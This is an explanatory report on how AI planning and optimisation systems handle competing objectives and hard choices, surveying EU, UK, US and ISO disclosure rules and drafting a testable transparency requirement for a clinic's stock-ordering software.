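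Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers can't recognise hard choices. A weighted sum gives every plan a number, so for any two plans, either one scores higher or they tie. A list of Pareto-efficient plans doesn't help, because it mixes hard choices with easy ones. If one plan costs a dollar more than another but halves late deliveries, the choice is easy, but both plans are efficient. A language model can write that a choice is hard, but Wang regards this as predicting what a person would say rather than weighing the options.

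Wang suggests giving the system several sets of weights, each of which a reasonable person could hold, and letting it rank one plan above another only when that plan scores better under every set. Suppose the delivery company considers any price from $1,500 to $2,500 reasonable for a percentage point of lateness. At $1,500, plan A beats plan C by $5,000, and at $2,500, plan C beats plan A by $5,000. If A became $1,000 cheaper, each plan would still win at one of those prices, so the system should report that neither is better. With a single price of $2,000, the plans would tie, and the same $1,000 would lead the system to recommend A.

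Wang has not tested this conceptual proposal. Somebody has to choose the range of acceptable weights, and a very wide range would make almost every decision look hard. Like any method based on weighted sums, the proposal would also never select plan B. Some philosophers reject its premise and think a hard choice has a right answer that we don't know. This disagreement matters in practice because more research might resolve uncertainty about the right weight, but it can't find a single right weight if there isn't one.

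According to Wang, a system that has identified a hard choice can pass it to a person, pick at random, or change its own objectives until it prefers one option. Wang doubts that current AI can change its objectives in the way people reconsider their priorities, and warns that doing so could make a system's goals harder to control and explain. A planning system can avoid that risk by discarding any plan that is worse than another on every objective, showing how the remaining plans differ, and passing the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

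That takes time, which a dispatcher assigning couriers every few seconds does not have. In such cases, managers should choose a default in advance. If the stakes are low, choosing at random can be fair, and it avoids always sending the same courier on the worst trip. If the stakes are higher, people can decide how to balance the objectives once, when they write the rule. Wang gives the example of researchers who simulated hundreds of ways to share donor livers, identified the efficient ones and let policymakers choose among them. The rule then ranks patients quickly, but the people who chose it remain responsible for the balance.

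### What each person needs to see

These cases give stronger support for letting operators see the balance than for letting them change it. An operator who can see the weight can report that it produces bad plans, as the people placing lungs did in effect when they departed from the official order. Managers need to know how often operators override the recommendations and why, since frequent overrides may mean that the weights are wrong, the work is impractical or the operators are ignoring the policy. People affected by a decision need to know how the formula affected their case, but they seldom need to see all of it.

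| Person | What they need to see | What they should be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The weights in force, who set them and when; what nearby plans would gain and lose; whether other reasonable weights would change the recommendation | Local facts, and the decision itself when the plan doesn't fit the case |
| Manager or public body | The full range of efficient plans; the effect on each group of people; the pattern of overrides and the reasons for them | The weights and limits, the range of acceptable weights, and the default for hard choices |
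| Affected person | Which objectives count; how the system scored their own case; examples of who gains and who loses under the rule | Wrong information about themselves, and the balance itself through consultation before it changes |

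## What do laws and standards require a recommendation to disclose?

A clinic in the European Union could probably use software that shows only "order 117 units" without breaking any law. EU rules require some companies to record the assumptions, objectives and risks behind an AI system, but much of this information goes to regulators or to people affected by a decision. Little of it has to reach the operator who approves the plan. Rules written for human analysts require more openness about assumptions and uncertainty.

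### Which planning systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act reserves its main disclosure duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment and critical infrastructure.

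Ordinary inventory planning is not on that list. The infrastructure entry covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not the supply of medicines or groceries. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, clarified what counts as a safety component. Its preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency.

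A simple stock formula may not count as AI. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI leave out some conventional optimisation software, but the Omnibus includes systems "based on search and optimisation" in a new list of AI technologies. If the clinic's software counts as AI, the clinic must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, as with any AI system. But it does not have to tell the nurse manager that the software values a missing unit at $8.

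The Commission has published examples from its draft guidelines in *Employment* and *Critical Infrastructure*. They may change, but they show where it would draw the line for planning systems:

| System | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shift scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, declined shifts and ratings | Yes | It evaluates workers and assigns tasks on that basis |
| System that assigns newly recruited teachers or doctors to public posts | Yes | It determines their working conditions and careers |
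| Tips telling couriers where demand will be high | No | Couriers can ignore them without a penalty or a record |
| System that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Traffic analysis that does not itself change the signals | No | Traffic systems can work without it |
| Electricity demand forecast for optimising the grid | No | Separate systems handle safety |
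| Forecast of grid imbalances every 15 minutes, supervised by a person | No | It has no direct link to the potential harm |

The Commission accepts that a bad forecast of grid imbalances could affect the grid's stability. The forecasting system still falls outside the high-risk category, even though the people who act on its forecasts may badly need to know its assumptions.

Staff rotas are harder to classify. The assignment of doctors to posts uses exam scores, preferences and seniority, not how they have behaved at work. A hospital therefore can't assume that the rules don't apply to its rota software just because the software ignores punctuality.

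### What the AI Act requires, and for whom

Suppose a hospital buys high-risk rota software that balances staffing costs, gaps in cover and nurses' preferences. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's official text, requires the provider to give the hospital instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The instructions must also include, "where applicable", information for interpreting the output. The article does not mention objectives, weights or rejected alternatives.

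*Annex IV* comes much closer to what an operator needs. It requires the provider to record in a technical file the assumptions behind key design choices, what the system is "designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its different parameters. But the provider prepares this file for regulators and has no general duty to give it to the hospital. The only trade-offs the annex mentions are those the provider made to comply with the Act, such as accepting lower accuracy in return for better security. It does not specifically require a record of how many unfilled shifts the software allows in order to save €1,000.

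A hospital could argue that Article 13 already entitles it to that figure, because the article requires enough transparency for a deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This reading is reasonable, since a rota is hard to judge without knowing what was given up to produce it. A provider could reply that the detailed list in the same article does not include weights. Courts are unlikely to settle the point soon because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

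Even if the hospital gets the information, the person approving the rota may not. *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people overseeing a system, as far as appropriate, to understand its limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in the law. Awareness alone may achieve little, since the chess students knew they relied too much on their AI tutor but continued to do so.

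*Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. Before using the software, it must tell the affected staff and their representatives that an AI system will help to set shifts, but this article does not entitle staff to know how the system balances their preferences against cost.

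*Article 86* may also give a nurse the right to a clear explanation from the hospital of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The weight on cost could be one of those elements, but the article doesn't specify this.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a traffic control system that can give some road users priority over others. Residents who wait longer at junctions as a result have no right to an explanation under this article, even if the delay seriously affects them. The provider must still give the road authority instructions and keep a technical file.

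### The postponed dates

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Type of high-risk system | New date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Shift scheduler, traffic lights |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 | AI in a medical device that needs independent assessment |

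If a provider puts a system such as rota software on the market before the relevant date, the new duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling the same model. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

Article 86's start date is less clear. The Omnibus postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the original date of 2 August 2026 still seems to apply. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. It is therefore doubtful whether a nurse could use Article 86 before December 2027.

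### What counts as a meaningful explanation

EU privacy law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. The customer asked a second Austrian court to enforce that ruling, and that court asked the EU Court of Justice what the firm had to do.

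According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its ruling in case C-203/22, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

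The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. A company would not meet this standard if a language model wrote a plausible reason after the decision, without any link to the calculation.

The Court also ruled that national law cannot deny access in every case involving a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. This procedure could be a useful model for disputes over weights, because an independent body could see the weights without making them public.

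The right applies to automated decisions about individuals that are based on their personal data. The clinic's weekly order is not such a decision, but a shift assignment might be. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score. A hospital therefore might not avoid the GDPR by having a manager click "approve" on every rota.

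Suppose a nurse gets a Sunday shift because she has declined two earlier shifts. The hospital could tell her that she would have had the Sunday off if she had declined only one. That would tell her how her data affected the result, but maybe nothing about how the hospital weighs staffing cover against cost. Article 86 of the EU AI Act might entitle her to more, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that Article 86 is relevant only when the GDPR gives the person no right to an explanation.

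### What platforms must tell couriers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires more disclosure about competing objectives than the AI Act does. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. Article 9 requires them to disclose the main parameters their automated decision systems take into account, the relative importance of those parameters, and how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences decisions. The duty covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a platform can't avoid it by having a dispatcher make the final decision.

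Workers must receive this information in writing, in plain language, by their first working day, before changes that affect their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Their representatives are entitled to more detail before the platform introduces a system, and national authorities can also request the information. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers will be able to contest decisions and have a person review significant ones.

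A platform could disclose the relative importance of its parameters and still mislead couriers. Suppose an app offers each order to the courier with the highest score, weighted 60% on closeness and 40% on customer rating. The closeness score falls from 1 to 0 over five kilometres, and the rating score rises from 0 to 1 as ratings go from one star to five. If every courier has between 4.7 and 5.0 stars, ratings can change the total score by at most 0.03 points, the same as being 250 metres closer. A courier who read "40% rating" would greatly overestimate its effect. As with the weights for donor lungs, people would learn more from worked examples than from percentages alone.

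The directive protects the couriers whose work the software organises, but it does not entitle the dispatcher to see what another assignment plan would gain or lose.

National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into their own law, and most missed the deadline. According to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites EUobserver, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had fully adopted it by then. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. In *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, Szabová (2026) expected the main provisions of a Czech draft law to take effect in January 2027.

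Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. Germany's upper house of parliament had asked the government for a bill in September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The European Commission can take late governments to court, which may lead to fines. But a courier generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so German couriers must rely on the GDPR and existing German law for now.

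### Rules for human analysts

Governments have long had a similar problem with human advisers, whose reports can also give a confident conclusion without showing the assumptions behind it. The UK government cancelled the 2012 West Coast rail franchise competition after finding mistakes in its own modelling. This prompted a review of official models, after which the Treasury published the Aqua Book, its guidance on government analysis, in 2015.

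The Aqua Book expects analysts to record their assumptions, have someone else check the work, and tell the person who commissioned it how uncertain the results are. Checking should be proportionate to what is at stake. The commissioner's duties include making sure the analysts understand the decision their work will support. This division of work is sensible for a hospital too, because a software company can't choose a shortage cost well without knowing what happens to patients when stock runs out.

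The Green Book, a companion guide, covers how to choose between ways to spend public money. It asks analysts to compare options and calculate "switching values", meaning how far an input must change before a different option becomes preferable. The students deciding whether to salt roads needed this kind of threshold alongside the chance of frost.

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015, with a technical amendment in 2022). Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. They must also assess plausible alternatives and describe the quality of their sources, which can include the age of the information. The directive distinguishes likelihood (the chance of an event) from confidence (how good the basis for a judgement is). Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence,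 because readers confuse them.

The distinction between likelihood and confidence would help the clinic's manager. "A 20% chance of running out" is a likelihood, while "low confidence, because the records leave out patients who went without" describes how far she can trust that estimate. The directive's standard vocabulary would help her less, because it defines "unlikely" as a chance of 20% to 45%. An analyst could describe running out as "unlikely" for an order of 103 units, where the risk is about 44%, and for an order of 115, where it is about 23%. A planning system already has the percentage and should show it.

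Directive 203 contains little guidance on competing objectives. The alternatives it covers are mostly different explanations of events or possible futures, because intelligence analysts are supposed to inform policy without choosing it. A planning system recommends an action, so it needs to show alternative plans as well.

### The ISO specification and US federal rules

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, is an international technical specification on making AI systems explainable. It describes what different groups of people may want from an explanation, which methods could provide it, and when in a system's life each method applies. Following it is voluntary. A hospital could cite it in a contract, but the specification does not require showing a stock planner the cost of a shortage, so the hospital would have to add that requirement itself.

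Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its purpose, expected benefits, data quality and possible harms. The agency must also train the system's users and make sure they can intervene. The assessment informs the agency's decision to use the system, but the memorandum does not require each recommendation to show its weights or alternatives. It also exempts national security systems, which would include military targeting software.

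Under a presidential order of July 2025, large language models that agencies buy should acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This could help an operator who asks a chatbot for advice. For an operator deciding how much to order, though, the risk of running out at each quantity would be far more useful than a general warning that demand is uncertain.

### The texts compared

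The table covers what each text expressly requires or recommends. "Partly" means that the text covers something related without asking for the full disclosure.

| Text | Assumptions | Competing objectives | Risk | Who receives it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Partly: conditions that affect accuracy | No | Yes: accuracy and foreseeable harms | The organisation using the system, in the instructions |
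| AI Act, Annex IV | Yes | Partly: what the system optimises for | Yes | Regulators, in a file prepared before sale |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Partly: the system's limitations | No | Partly: limitations and automation bias | The people overseeing the system, during use |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No | No | No | Staff, before workplace use; people subject to its decisions learn that AI is involved |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Partly: main elements of the decision | No | The affected person, on request after a decision |
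| GDPR, after case C-203/22 | Partly: which personal data mattered and how | Partly: the principles applied | No | The affected person, on request |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 9 | Partly: data and main parameters | Yes: relative importance of main parameters | No | Workers by their first day; representatives before use; authorities on request |
| Aqua Book | Yes | Partly: the decision the analysis must support | Yes | The person who commissioned the analysis, with the results |
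| Directive 203 | Yes | No | Yes: likelihood and confidence | Readers of an intelligence report, in the report |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Guidance only | Guidance only | Guidance only | Depends on what each group needs |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Partly: purpose and data quality | Partly: expected benefits and harms | Yes | The agency, before use |

None of these texts expressly requires software to show operators all three disclosures at the time they make a decision. A hospital that wants this will have to write it into its own contract or policy.

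### A requirement the clinic could test

A contract that only asks for "sufficient transparency" would leave the hospital and its supplier arguing about whether a screen complies. The following draft instead sets out what the clinic's nurse manager must see and how the hospital would check it:

1. Before the operator confirms an order, the system must show the recommended quantity and the information in points 2 to 5 on one screen.
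2. **Assumptions.** The system must show average demand and its usual variation, the date of the last record, and whether the records include unmet demand.
3. **Competing objectives.** The system must show the cost it assigns to one unit of overage and one unit of shortage, who approved each figure and when. It must also show the range of shortage costs for which the recommended order stays within $5 a week of the best one.
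4. **Risk.** The system must show the chance of running out, the expected overage and shortage in units, and the expected cost.
5. **Alternatives.** The system must show the same risk and cost figures for one smaller and one larger order. Each must change the chance of running out by at least five percentage points.
6. Every figure must come from the calculation that produced the recommendation.
7. The operator must be able to order a different quantity without giving a reason. The system must record both quantities and what the screen showed.

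The clinic's postcard-sized panel would need only a few additions to comply, such as the $2 cost of a leftover unit and the name of whoever approved each cost. A supplier can provide all this without revealing how its forecasting model works, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse.

The hospital can test point 6 by changing one input at a time, as it would to check a chatbot's reasons. Here, the order, risk and cost on the screen must all change correctly. For example, if a missing unit costs $2 instead of $8, the order should fall to 100 and the chance of running out should rise to 50%.

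A system could pass these tests with a screen that nobody understands. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement for effective human oversight. The hospital therefore also needs to test whether people understand the screen.

The hospital could ask 20 managers to review ten practice orders each, two of which contain a mistake they could recognise, such as a shortage cost of $3 instead of $8. The screen might pass if the managers catch at least 32 of the 40 mistakes and make no more than 16 of the 160 sound orders noticeably worse. These thresholds are a starting point, and the hospital should set stricter ones where a shortage could kill someone. It should also give a similar group only the recommended quantities, to find out how much the extra information helps. Catching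 32 of 40 mistakes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 65% to 90%, so a screen that only just passes needs a larger test.
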